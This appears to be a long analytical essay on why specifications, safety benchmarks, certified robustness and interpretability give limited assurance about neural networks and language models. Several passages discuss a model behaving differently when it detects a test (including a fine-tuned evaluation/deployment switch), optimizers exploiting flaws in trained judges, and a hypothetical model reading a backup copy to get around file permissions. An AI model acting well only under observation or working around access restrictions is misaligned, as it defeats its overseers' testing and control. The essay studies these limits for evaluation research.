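People who call a specification complete or incomplete may be talking about coverage, compliance or knowledge. Coverage is whether the specification settles, for every possible input, which outputs are acceptable. Compliance is whether the system's outputs are acceptable. Knowledge is whether anyone can find out that the system complies, using tests or proofs that people can carry out. When an evaluator misses a model's hidden preference, the problem is one of knowledge.

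A table that lists the right label for every possible picture would have perfect coverage, but nobody could write or store it. For color pictures 32 pixels square, it would need 256^3072 rows, or about 10^7398, because each of the 3,072 values can take 256 levels. Someone would also have to choose a label for every row, although most of the pictures would look like static. Even with the finished table, an engineer would know only what the network ought to answer, and would still have to compare its answers with the table row by row. The rules of addition are more useful than such a table because they are short and a shopkeeper can apply them to a bill that nobody has seen before.

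A system can fail to meet a specification even when the specification covers every case. The rules of Go settle every position, but KataGo still lost to the ring attack. A system can also meet a specification without anyone knowing that it does. When every known attack on a picture fails, the network may be robust to all small changes to that picture, or the attacks may have missed a change that would fool it.

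### What published specifications settle

Language model companies publish specifications that do not try to cover every case. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so a developer's instruction generally overrides a user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a few absolute prohibitions and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgment, guided by a long description of the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

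Suppose a model repairing a program needs a file that it has no permission to open, and it finds a copy in a backup folder that it can open. Under Microsoft's rule, if reading the copy would get around the restriction, the model has to stop and report that it failed, however important the repair is. But the rule doesn't settle whether reading the copy would get around the restriction. An administrator may have forgotten to lock the folder, or may have left it open for this purpose.

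Behavior depends on the trained network wherever the text leaves room for judgment. Two models trained on the same document could both follow its explicit instructions and still treat the backup folder differently, and nobody could predict from the document how each would treat it. Adding rules about folders would help only with folders. Rudner and Toner wrote in 2021 that no widely applicable test or theory could ensure that a system does what its designers want. They worried most about faults that stay hidden in testing and appear only after long or large-scale use.

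### What a clean test result shows

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. So after *n* tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests of language models and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 0.57%. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate would pass every test.

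| True failure rate | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1% and almost no evidence against 0.01%. Kaur's arithmetic is a fair answer to critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. It also shows that a somewhat larger benchmark cannot rule out very rare failures, since bounding the failure rate at 0.001% takes about 300,000 clean tests.

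The rule assumes independent tests, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If *m* prompts share a template and their results have correlation ρ, the usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A prompt can also pass once and fail later. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of responses even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. A prompt that fails at that rate would pass three tries in a row 84% of the time.

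The most serious limit is that the bound holds only for the distribution the tests came from. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. This gap is unsurprising because most users don't ask for anything harmful, and Kaur points out that the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. But without an assumption about how the two distributions are related, finding no failures in one places no limit on failures in the other.

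Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, however, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Evaluators therefore need to know how often their methods succeed against known unsafe and known safe models, and Kaur says that developers almost never report these rates.

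### Rare failures and search

A failure rate may be the wrong thing to measure when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the perturbation set lets each value in a 32-by-32 color picture move by up to 8 of its 256 levels. Each value then has up to 17 settings, so the picture has up to 17^3072 variants, or about 10^3780. A computer that had tested a billion variants per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27 of them. If it had picked them at random and found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 3 × 10^−27, so there could still be some 10^3753 failures. An attacker needs only one, and she can use the gradient to work out which way to change each value instead of sampling at random. Against an ordinary network, she can usually find a failure in a few dozen steps.

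*Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues, shows how a network can be almost always right and still have errors everywhere (described in Davis 2024, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*). The network was trained to identify which of two concentric spheres a point was on, where the spheres had radii 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random ones, but most of the axes of its decision boundary were in the wrong place.

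A worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network computes

Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ²

and answers "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. To be right about points that lie along an axis, it needs a weight between 0.59 and 1 for that axis. Take 500 dimensions, and let half the weights be 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so that every one of them is wrong. The length of a random point is spread almost evenly over the 500 dimensions, so the total depends on the average weight, which is 0.8. It comes to about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and both answers are right. Random sampling would find an error less than once in 10^15 tries. But from a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error on the same sphere is only about 0.26 away, whereas two random points on it are about 1.41 apart.

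Davis argues that adversarial examples show how little we understand about what a network has learned, whether or not an attacker is present. This is a reply to people who think a classifier is good enough if it works on every input we are likely to meet. An AI system may also find adversarial examples itself, if it generates plans and uses a trained network to score them. Suppose one plan in a million is bad but scores higher than every good plan. If the system proposes a single plan at random, the risk of choosing such a plan is one in a million. If it generates ten million and keeps the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly choose a bad one.

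Researchers have long disagreed about whether they can remove such errors. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, predicted that functions learned by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that classifying every small variant of a picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, but with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. Davis leans toward Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes designed with robust networks also change what people see.

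In the discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for each result. Researchers assume that small changes to a photograph don't change its label, but nobody has the list or the labels for every plan that a very capable system might devise. Another commenter suggested that some categories have no smooth boundary to learn, since a tiny change to a business plan might turn a profitable company into a bankrupt one. That may be true of business plans, but it does not explain an image classifier's errors, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

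Christiano's prediction was conditional on enough capacity and data, so the errors that remain in today's most robust image classifiers do not refute it. But they do mean that a determined search will probably find errors in any trained judge used today. The objection about labels is harder to answer with a larger network because it concerns what people can specify.

### Models that pass the same tests

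Models that do equally well on ordinary test data can behave differently elsewhere, so an evaluator can't infer from good test results alone what kind of model she has. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models. For example, eye-scan classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had similar accuracy on the standard test but differed in accuracy on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

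Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a more general claim about tests of language models. He calls a finite test protocol an evaluation regime, *E*. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model, for instance that it always behaves as intended and that it does so only when it detects a test. They are behaviorally equivalent under *E* if

P_θ(*D*) = P_θ′(*D*) for every dataset *D* that the regime could produce,

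where P_θ(*D*) is the probability of collecting *D* if θ is true. His theorem makes three assumptions.

1. The evaluator sees the model's behavior only in a finite set of interactions.
2. Some of the possible models can respond to signs that a test is under way.
3. There are two different hypotheses that imply the same behavior throughout the tested interactions and different behavior outside them.

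It concludes that no test within the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart.

The result follows almost immediately from the third assumption, because two models that behave identically in every tested interaction get identical test results. The proof does not use the second assumption. The same problem arises with a cash register, which does not detect tests. If it were tested only on bills under $100, the results would fit both a machine that adds correctly and one that fails above $100. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and says that behavioral tests remain indispensable. The result precisely states a limit on finite testing, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model that passed its tests has a hidden flaw.

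The practical question is how likely the third assumption is to hold for a real model with harmful behavior. In one of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations, two programs moved through a simulated grid with lava. The first always avoided the lava, and the second took a risky shortcut wherever there were few guardrails. Every test layout had guardrails, and across 100,000 test runs the first program failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

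He also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its system prompt indicated evaluation and another when it indicated deployment. It did this perfectly on new requests. When he reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. It gave the deployment label correctly in only one of 1,440 cases.

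Santos-Grueiro argues that because this training was easy, a preference for simple solutions will not keep such models from arising. His experiment doesn't establish this, because he trained the model to switch. It shows that a switch can exist, but not that training for something else would produce one. The switch also depended on exact wording, so it would hide a model's behavior poorly. Stronger evidence that models change their behavior with the prompt comes from cases where nobody intended the change, such as the student model that named wolves mostly under its training prompt.

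His paper also contains a more encouraging result. Let *I* be the information, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), that all the model's observations together give it about whether it is in a test or in real use. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, the overall distributions of its actions in them can differ by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.005 nats, for example, no kind of action can be more than 10 percentage points more frequent in use than in tests. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits how differently a model can behave in the two, whatever its weights are. But 10 points is a lot if the action is dangerous, and the tests have to resemble real use in rare situations as well as common ones.

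Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the cost of a mismatch. Suppose that a condition triggers bad behavior, and that it occurs with probability ε in tests and δ in use. If the trigger raises the average loss by *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after *m* random tests every method of estimating the average loss in use has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

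(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

One of his examples is a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in testing but constantly does in use. If snow falls on one in 10,000 test drives and nine in ten real drives, and raises the loss by 0.5, the expected error after 1,000 test drives is at least 0.10. It would take about 30,000 test drives to have a 95% chance of seeing snow even once.

The obvious remedy is to test the car in snow. When evaluators can choose their inputs, Srivastava's general bound depends on ε instead of δ, and in this example it falls to about 0.00001. He gets a large error again only by assuming a trigger that, like a cryptographic key, nobody could guess without the secret. So the limit is serious when evaluators don't know which condition matters, and patterns that people don't perceive are a natural source of such conditions.

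### Guarantees for every input in a set

Testing variants one at a time is hopeless, but a proof can cover all of them at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f* and build a new one, *g*. To label a picture, *g* adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, asks *f* for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If *f* gives the top label to noisy copies with probability at least *p*₁, and every other label with probability at most *p*₂, then *g* gives the same label after every change to the picture with a total length below

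*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two labels, the formula reduces to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁). If σ is 0.5, *R* is 0.64 when 90% of noisy copies get the top label and 1.16 when 99% do.

The proof for two labels considers the worst classifier that *f* could be. Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. Of all the classifiers that give the top label to a fraction *p*₁ of the original cloud, the one that suffers most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. Even that classifier still gives the top label with probability

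Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁), so the top label keeps its majority.

The argument doesn't depend on what is inside *f*. The engineer has to estimate *p*₁ by sampling, but here she chose the noise distribution herself, so a bound on *p*₁ under that distribution is what she needs. The theorem then turns this bound on an average into a worst-case guarantee. The estimate, and therefore the guarantee, has a small chance of being wrong, which she can set in advance.

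Sampling also requires a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, which would take more than 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 pictures. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, under the rule of three up to 0.003% of all possible noisy copies might not, which limits *R* to about four times σ.

Other methods give guarantees without that element of chance. Formal verification translates the network and the permitted changes into a system of constraints, and a solver then either proves that no permitted change alters the label or finds one that does. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified networks, that this problem is NP-complete for common networks, so the work can grow very quickly with their size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no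 exact method that had scaled to networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Faster verifiers solve a simplified problem, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a picture that is in fact safe.

The tutorial focuses on networks designed to have limited sensitivity. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by some distance moves the list of output scores by at most *L* times that distance. If the top score leads the next by a margin *M*, no input change smaller than *M*/(*L*√2) can alter the label. An engineer can compute this guarantee from a single run of the network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network, so 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, which makes the guarantee useless. Designers therefore give every layer a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large margins.

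### Certified accuracy today

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that the label will stay the same under any change up to a stated length. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for changes up to length 0.5 and 37% for changes up to 1.0. A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at length 1.5 and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at length 0.75, both higher than any method it was compared with. On CIFAR-10 at length 2.0, the best noise setting reported gives 12.5%. A guarantee at length 2.0 covers all 10^3780 variants of an image in which each value changes by at most 8 levels, because changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels has a total length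 of 1.74.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench resists known attacks on about 75% of pictures, where an attack can change each value by up to 8 levels. The gap between the proven 12.5% and this 75% gives a fair idea of how much apparent robustness nobody can yet prove. The comparison is rough, because the designers aimed to resist different kinds of change and a guarantee of 2.0 covers many changes that the benchmark leaves out.

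Certification methods are still improving. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports gains on CIFAR-10 of 2.7% at length 0.75 and 3.8% at length 1.00 for a form of smoothing that cleans up the noisy copies before classifying them. Most networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant had at most 32 million weights until Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built versions with one to two billion. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet at length 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this type, and it was still improving as the networks grew.

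Step (4) of the argument about specifications is that a task-level specification does not settle or predict behavior on the inputs where unnoticed patterns matter. These results show that step (4) is false for the requirement "give the same label after every change shorter than *R*" when the input is a picture with a certificate. An engineer can predict the system's answer to any of the permitted variants of that picture without looking at any of them, and with smoothing she can do so without examining the network's weights. She must first run the system on the original picture, however, because neither the label nor the certificate follows from the task description.

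### What certificates leave out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same for every nearby picture. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer while the system is in use, and that no current approach comes close. Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, but only for test pictures that people have labeled. For new pictures, it is an estimate from that sample and applies only to pictures from the same distribution.

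Each certificate is also specific to one image. The guarantee for a new image may cover large changes or only small ones, or there may be no guarantee. A hospital could accept the answers that are guaranteed against large changes and send the other scans to a radiologist. With smoothing, however, the hospital would have to run the network thousands of times per scan and use the smoothed classifier, because the guarantee does not apply to the original network.

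A proof also does not help in choosing the right perturbation set. A certified set can leave out a slightly shifted photograph, or include a change that should alter the diagnosis.

The difficulties are greater for language models. Brau and colleagues point out that attention, the operation at the center of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, because the input helps determine the weights that the layer applies to it. They know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, although researchers have designed substitutes for standard attention. Smoothing avoids this obstacle because it works with any classifier, but it still needs a distance between inputs. A proof also needs a mathematical statement of what to prove, such as "the same label within distance *R*." Nobody has yet found a way to translate "fail the task rather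 than work around the rules" into a statement that a verifier could use to check whether reading the file in the backup folder is allowed.

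## What knowledge of a network's internals adds

When tests cover too little and no proof is available, an engineer can look inside the network. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior by what happens inside it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares research that ignores the internals to behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained human behavior by stimulus and response alone. Psychologists turned away from behaviorism in the 1960s because it could not account for abilities such as learning a language.

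Davies and Khakzar also point out that one can easily apply Marr's levels to a trained network without learning anything. At his middle level, one can always answer that the representations are lists of numbers and the procedure is to run them through the layers, which is true of every network. A useful answer identifies what the numbers stand for and what the network computes from them.

### The case for joining the levels

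He and colleagues argue that findings at each level narrow the search at the others. Their main example is deception by AI systems. At the computational level, researchers have to define lying and ask what purpose it serves. At the middle level, they ask how a model represents what is true and whether to say it. At the lowest level, they ask which components do this. Suppose an engineer finds a component that is active whenever a model writes something false. Without a definition that separates lying from honest error, she cannot tell which one the component indicates. Similarly, scientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

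Adversarial examples provide another reason to study behavior and internals together. Adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret, and some methods for making networks easier to interpret also make them more robust. A successful attack reveals something the network responds to, even if nobody can name it. An explanation of a network is also more credible if someone can use it to design an attack that works.

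To help with control, an account that connects a network's internals to the task description must predict, from facts about the network, where its behavior will depart from that description. The prediction should come before anyone has seen the failure, because people can find an explanation for almost any failure afterward. Ideally, the account would also specify what the model will do instead and come with an estimate of how many failures it misses.

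### A failure predicted from the inside

When a language model continues text whose lines have a fixed maximum width, it has to start a new line if the next word will not fit. The model receives tokens with no lengths attached, so it has to learn to count characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Including the space before it, the word "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line before "aluminum".

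The model represents the character count as a position along a curve, which lies mostly within six dimensions of its internal activity. Replacing the count with a different one changed the line breaks. Much of the counting takes place in attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of these heads normally link each line break to the previous one, which marks where to start counting.

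Gurnee and colleagues then found that in records of changes to computer code, the same heads sometimes linked to the string "@@" instead. The string is a separator there, so it may make sense to start the count from it. It means nothing in ordinary prose, but the finding suggested that it would still disrupt the count. To test this, they inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads linked to it as expected, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

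The rule "Keep every line within 50 characters" gives no reason to expect this failure. Odd text alone doesn't explain it either, because a line break was still the most likely prediction after most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried in the same positions. The few pairs that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or separators, and many of these also drew the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break.

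This is a real prediction from the model's internals, but a narrow one. The analysis led the researchers to one harmful string, and they found the rest by trial and error. Nobody knows how many more there are. The researchers also chose a task that the model does consistently well, because such tasks are likely to have clearer mechanisms, and they say the geometric analysis took a lot of their time.

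### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict errors on a larger scale, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, so the model has to identify whether that is the first or second of the two names.

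The researchers used sentences that the model completes correctly to locate the part of its internal activity that carries this choice. To check a new sentence, they copied that part of the activity from the new sentence into the model while it processed several of the earlier sentences. If the copied activity made the model pick the first name in each, for example, it clearly carried the choice "first". In that case, the model had probably computed the choice properly for the new sentence, and its answer was probably right.

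Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the language of the names was changed, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The internal check scored 0.997 at predicting which answers were right, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.767. The internal check was the best method in eight of ten tests with altered inputs. It did less well where researchers only partly understand the mechanism. On longer prompts in an instruction-following task, it scored 0.860, while the model's confidence scored 0.931.

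The check can flag an error only after someone supplies the input, so it does not show where to look for failures. The study used ordinary alterations, such as typos, translations and rewordings. It did not test attacks, in which someone would try to fool the check as well as the model.

### Explanations that fit only the successes

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, gets more than 99% of such name sentences right. Researchers have found several circuits, small parts of the network that can do this task with the rest disabled. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether these circuits also reproduce GPT-2's mistakes. They replaced the activity outside each circuit with averages, then compared the circuit's choice between the two names with the full model's.

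| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Agreement where GPT-2 is right | Agreement where GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 attention heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (automated) | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (automated) | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (automated) | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuits were usually right where GPT-2 was wrong, because there are only two names to choose from and a circuit that does not reproduce an error picks the correct one. Since errors are rare, the circuit found by hand still agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all prompts. An average score therefore makes it look like a nearly complete explanation, although it explains how GPT-2 does the task and leaves out most of what makes GPT-2 fail.

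Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. They restored attention heads at 63 positions and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong. The share of GPT-2's errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

These figures show how well each circuit would work as a warning system for GPT-2's errors. The original circuit picks the wrong name on about 202 prompts, and GPT-2 is wrong on 32 of those. The extended circuit picks the wrong name on about 445, and GPT-2 is wrong on 169 of those. It would therefore catch three quarters of GPT-2's errors, but only 38% of its warnings would be correct.

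The restored heads carry information about the object that changes hands, among other things, although the task does not depend on the object. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would carry for the word "snack", the circuit went back to giving the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. But Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object matters, so an engineer cannot yet predict which objects will cause errors. She could test objects on the extended circuit, but it would be simpler to test them on GPT-2 itself.

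More than one circuit may also fit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods find structurally different circuits for the same computation depending on how common the words in the input are. Finding one circuit therefore doesn't show that everything outside it is irrelevant.

### Whether an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their work on non-robust features that, as long as models rely on such features, we cannot expect explanations that are both "human-meaningful" and faithful to the model. A faithful explanation has to include everything the model uses, even patterns that mean nothing to people. Methods that force explanations to look sensible may hide those patterns, so getting understandable explanations requires changing how the model learns.

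In the earlier example with two numbers, the rule was the sign of *x*₁ + 40*x*₂. Suppose *x*₁ measures something people recognize, the fragile *x*₂ does not, and someone explains the rule by *x*₁ alone. This explanation matches the rule's answers on about 84% of ordinary inputs. Under the worst shift of 0.2, it would still lead us to expect a correct answer about 84% of the time, but the rule is right only 9% of the time. Much like the circuits for GPT-2, the explanation fails on the inputs where people most need it.

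Whether the general conclusion follows depends on what "meaningful" means. If it means "expressed in everyday concepts such as ears and tails", the argument holds for any pattern that those concepts can't describe. There may be fewer such patterns than Ilyas and colleagues assumed, because some non-robust features seem to respond to small parts of recognizable things.

The argument does not rule out mathematical or statistical descriptions. Ilyas and colleagues give one when they describe fragile directions by how little the data vary along them. "Add the first number to 40 times the second" is also completely faithful, and it is useful. With it, a person can calculate that an input with the average score of 5 changes sides after a shift of 0.125 in *x*₂, and can understand this without knowing what *x*₂ looks like.

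The weights of a network that classifies photographs are a complete mathematical description of it, but the description is too long to use, because nobody can tell from millions of weights where the network will fail. An engineer needs a summary that is short enough to reason with and still accurate on altered inputs. The curve that represents character counts is such a summary for one small part of one model. It is not yet known whether equally short summaries exist for the non-robust features of an image classifier. Ilyas and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a limit on all explanation, but it is a good reason to distrust explanations that mention only things people recognize.

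### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Large models have too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers often automate the work. They use a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activity into features, then show a language model passages in which a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. To score the description, they mark words in other passages and ask a language model which marked words fit the description. A high score means the description helps to identify the words that activate the feature.

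In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this procedure on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions.

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before training.
- The trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance.
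- The same, but with the learned representations of individual tokens left in place.
- As a control, the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of every token it received, so that no word looked the same twice.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Training on a billion tokens for two of the models gave similar results.

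The descriptions of features in random networks could still be accurate. One such feature was active on the word "small", and its description began with "adjectives describing size". Random weights preserve information about the input word, so some features respond to single words even without training. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased through the layers of the trained model but not through those of the random networks.

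They conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. The result matters for control because a random network cannot do any useful task, so an accurate description of what activates a feature can be useless for predicting when a model will succeed or fail. Researchers also need to show how the feature affects the output, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they changed a model's internal character count and found that its line breaks changed too.

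### Control without a full explanation

Engineers control many things they cannot fully explain. A bridge designer needs to know how much load a beam can carry, but she doesn't need a theory of every crystal in the steel. She leaves a margin for error, restricts traffic and adds spare supports. On this view, people could control a neural network in the same way, without a complete account of it at any level.

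These methods depend on continuity, as the computer scientist David Parnas explained after he resigned from a US government panel on missile defense. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that continuous functions describe how traditionally engineered products behave within their normal operating range, so small changes in the input cause small changes in the output. Software has an enormous number of separate states and lacks this property, which he considered a basic reason for its unreliability.

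Neural networks do not fit neatly on either side of this division. An image classifier's scores usually change continuously as the pixels change, as in a traditional product, but they can change so steeply that continuity gives no useful margin. An engineer who relies on tolerances measures a few points and assumes that nearby ones behave alike, and adversarial examples violate that assumption. Certified guarantees restore a tolerance, but only around particular inputs.

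Restricting the operating conditions helps against noise, blur and unfamiliar equipment. For example, a hospital can accept scans from only one type of machine and reject poor ones. An adversarial scan can pass these checks because it comes from the right machine and differs from a good scan by only a few brightness levels per pixel. Limits on who can submit scans, see the weights or query the model thousands of times are more promising. Knowledge of the internals can also suggest a restriction. For example, someone who knows about "@@" can easily keep it out of ordinary prose.

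Redundancy depends on components failing independently. Parnas had seen software survive partial failures only where experience showed which failures were likely, components failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. If two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of ordinary pictures and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. Adversarial examples break this assumption because they often transfer from one network to another. Standard attacks on Nakkiran's network also fooled a newly trained one more than half the time, so a second network would have missed most of them. An attacker who knew about both networks could have targeted them together.

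Language models from different companies can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

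*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate the weaknesses the models share, because the study defined error as the forecast minus the outcome. Forecasters who all correctly gave each flip of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

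*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that if all the models are wrong together on a fraction β of questions, a system that picks one of their answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time. Testing the models in pairs does not determine β. For example, if three models are each wrong on 10% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 3%, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 3%. The best possible accuracy is then between 97% and 100%, compared with 99.9% if the errors were independent.

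Redundancy works better when the components fail for different reasons. Attacks transfer less well between networks trained by different methods. A human reviewer will seldom mistake a slightly altered picture of a dog for a cat, though employing one gives up much of the benefit of automation. An engineer can measure how often two models have failed together on past inputs, but to predict whether they will both fail on an input that an attacker has yet to design, she has to study their internals and find out which patterns they both use.
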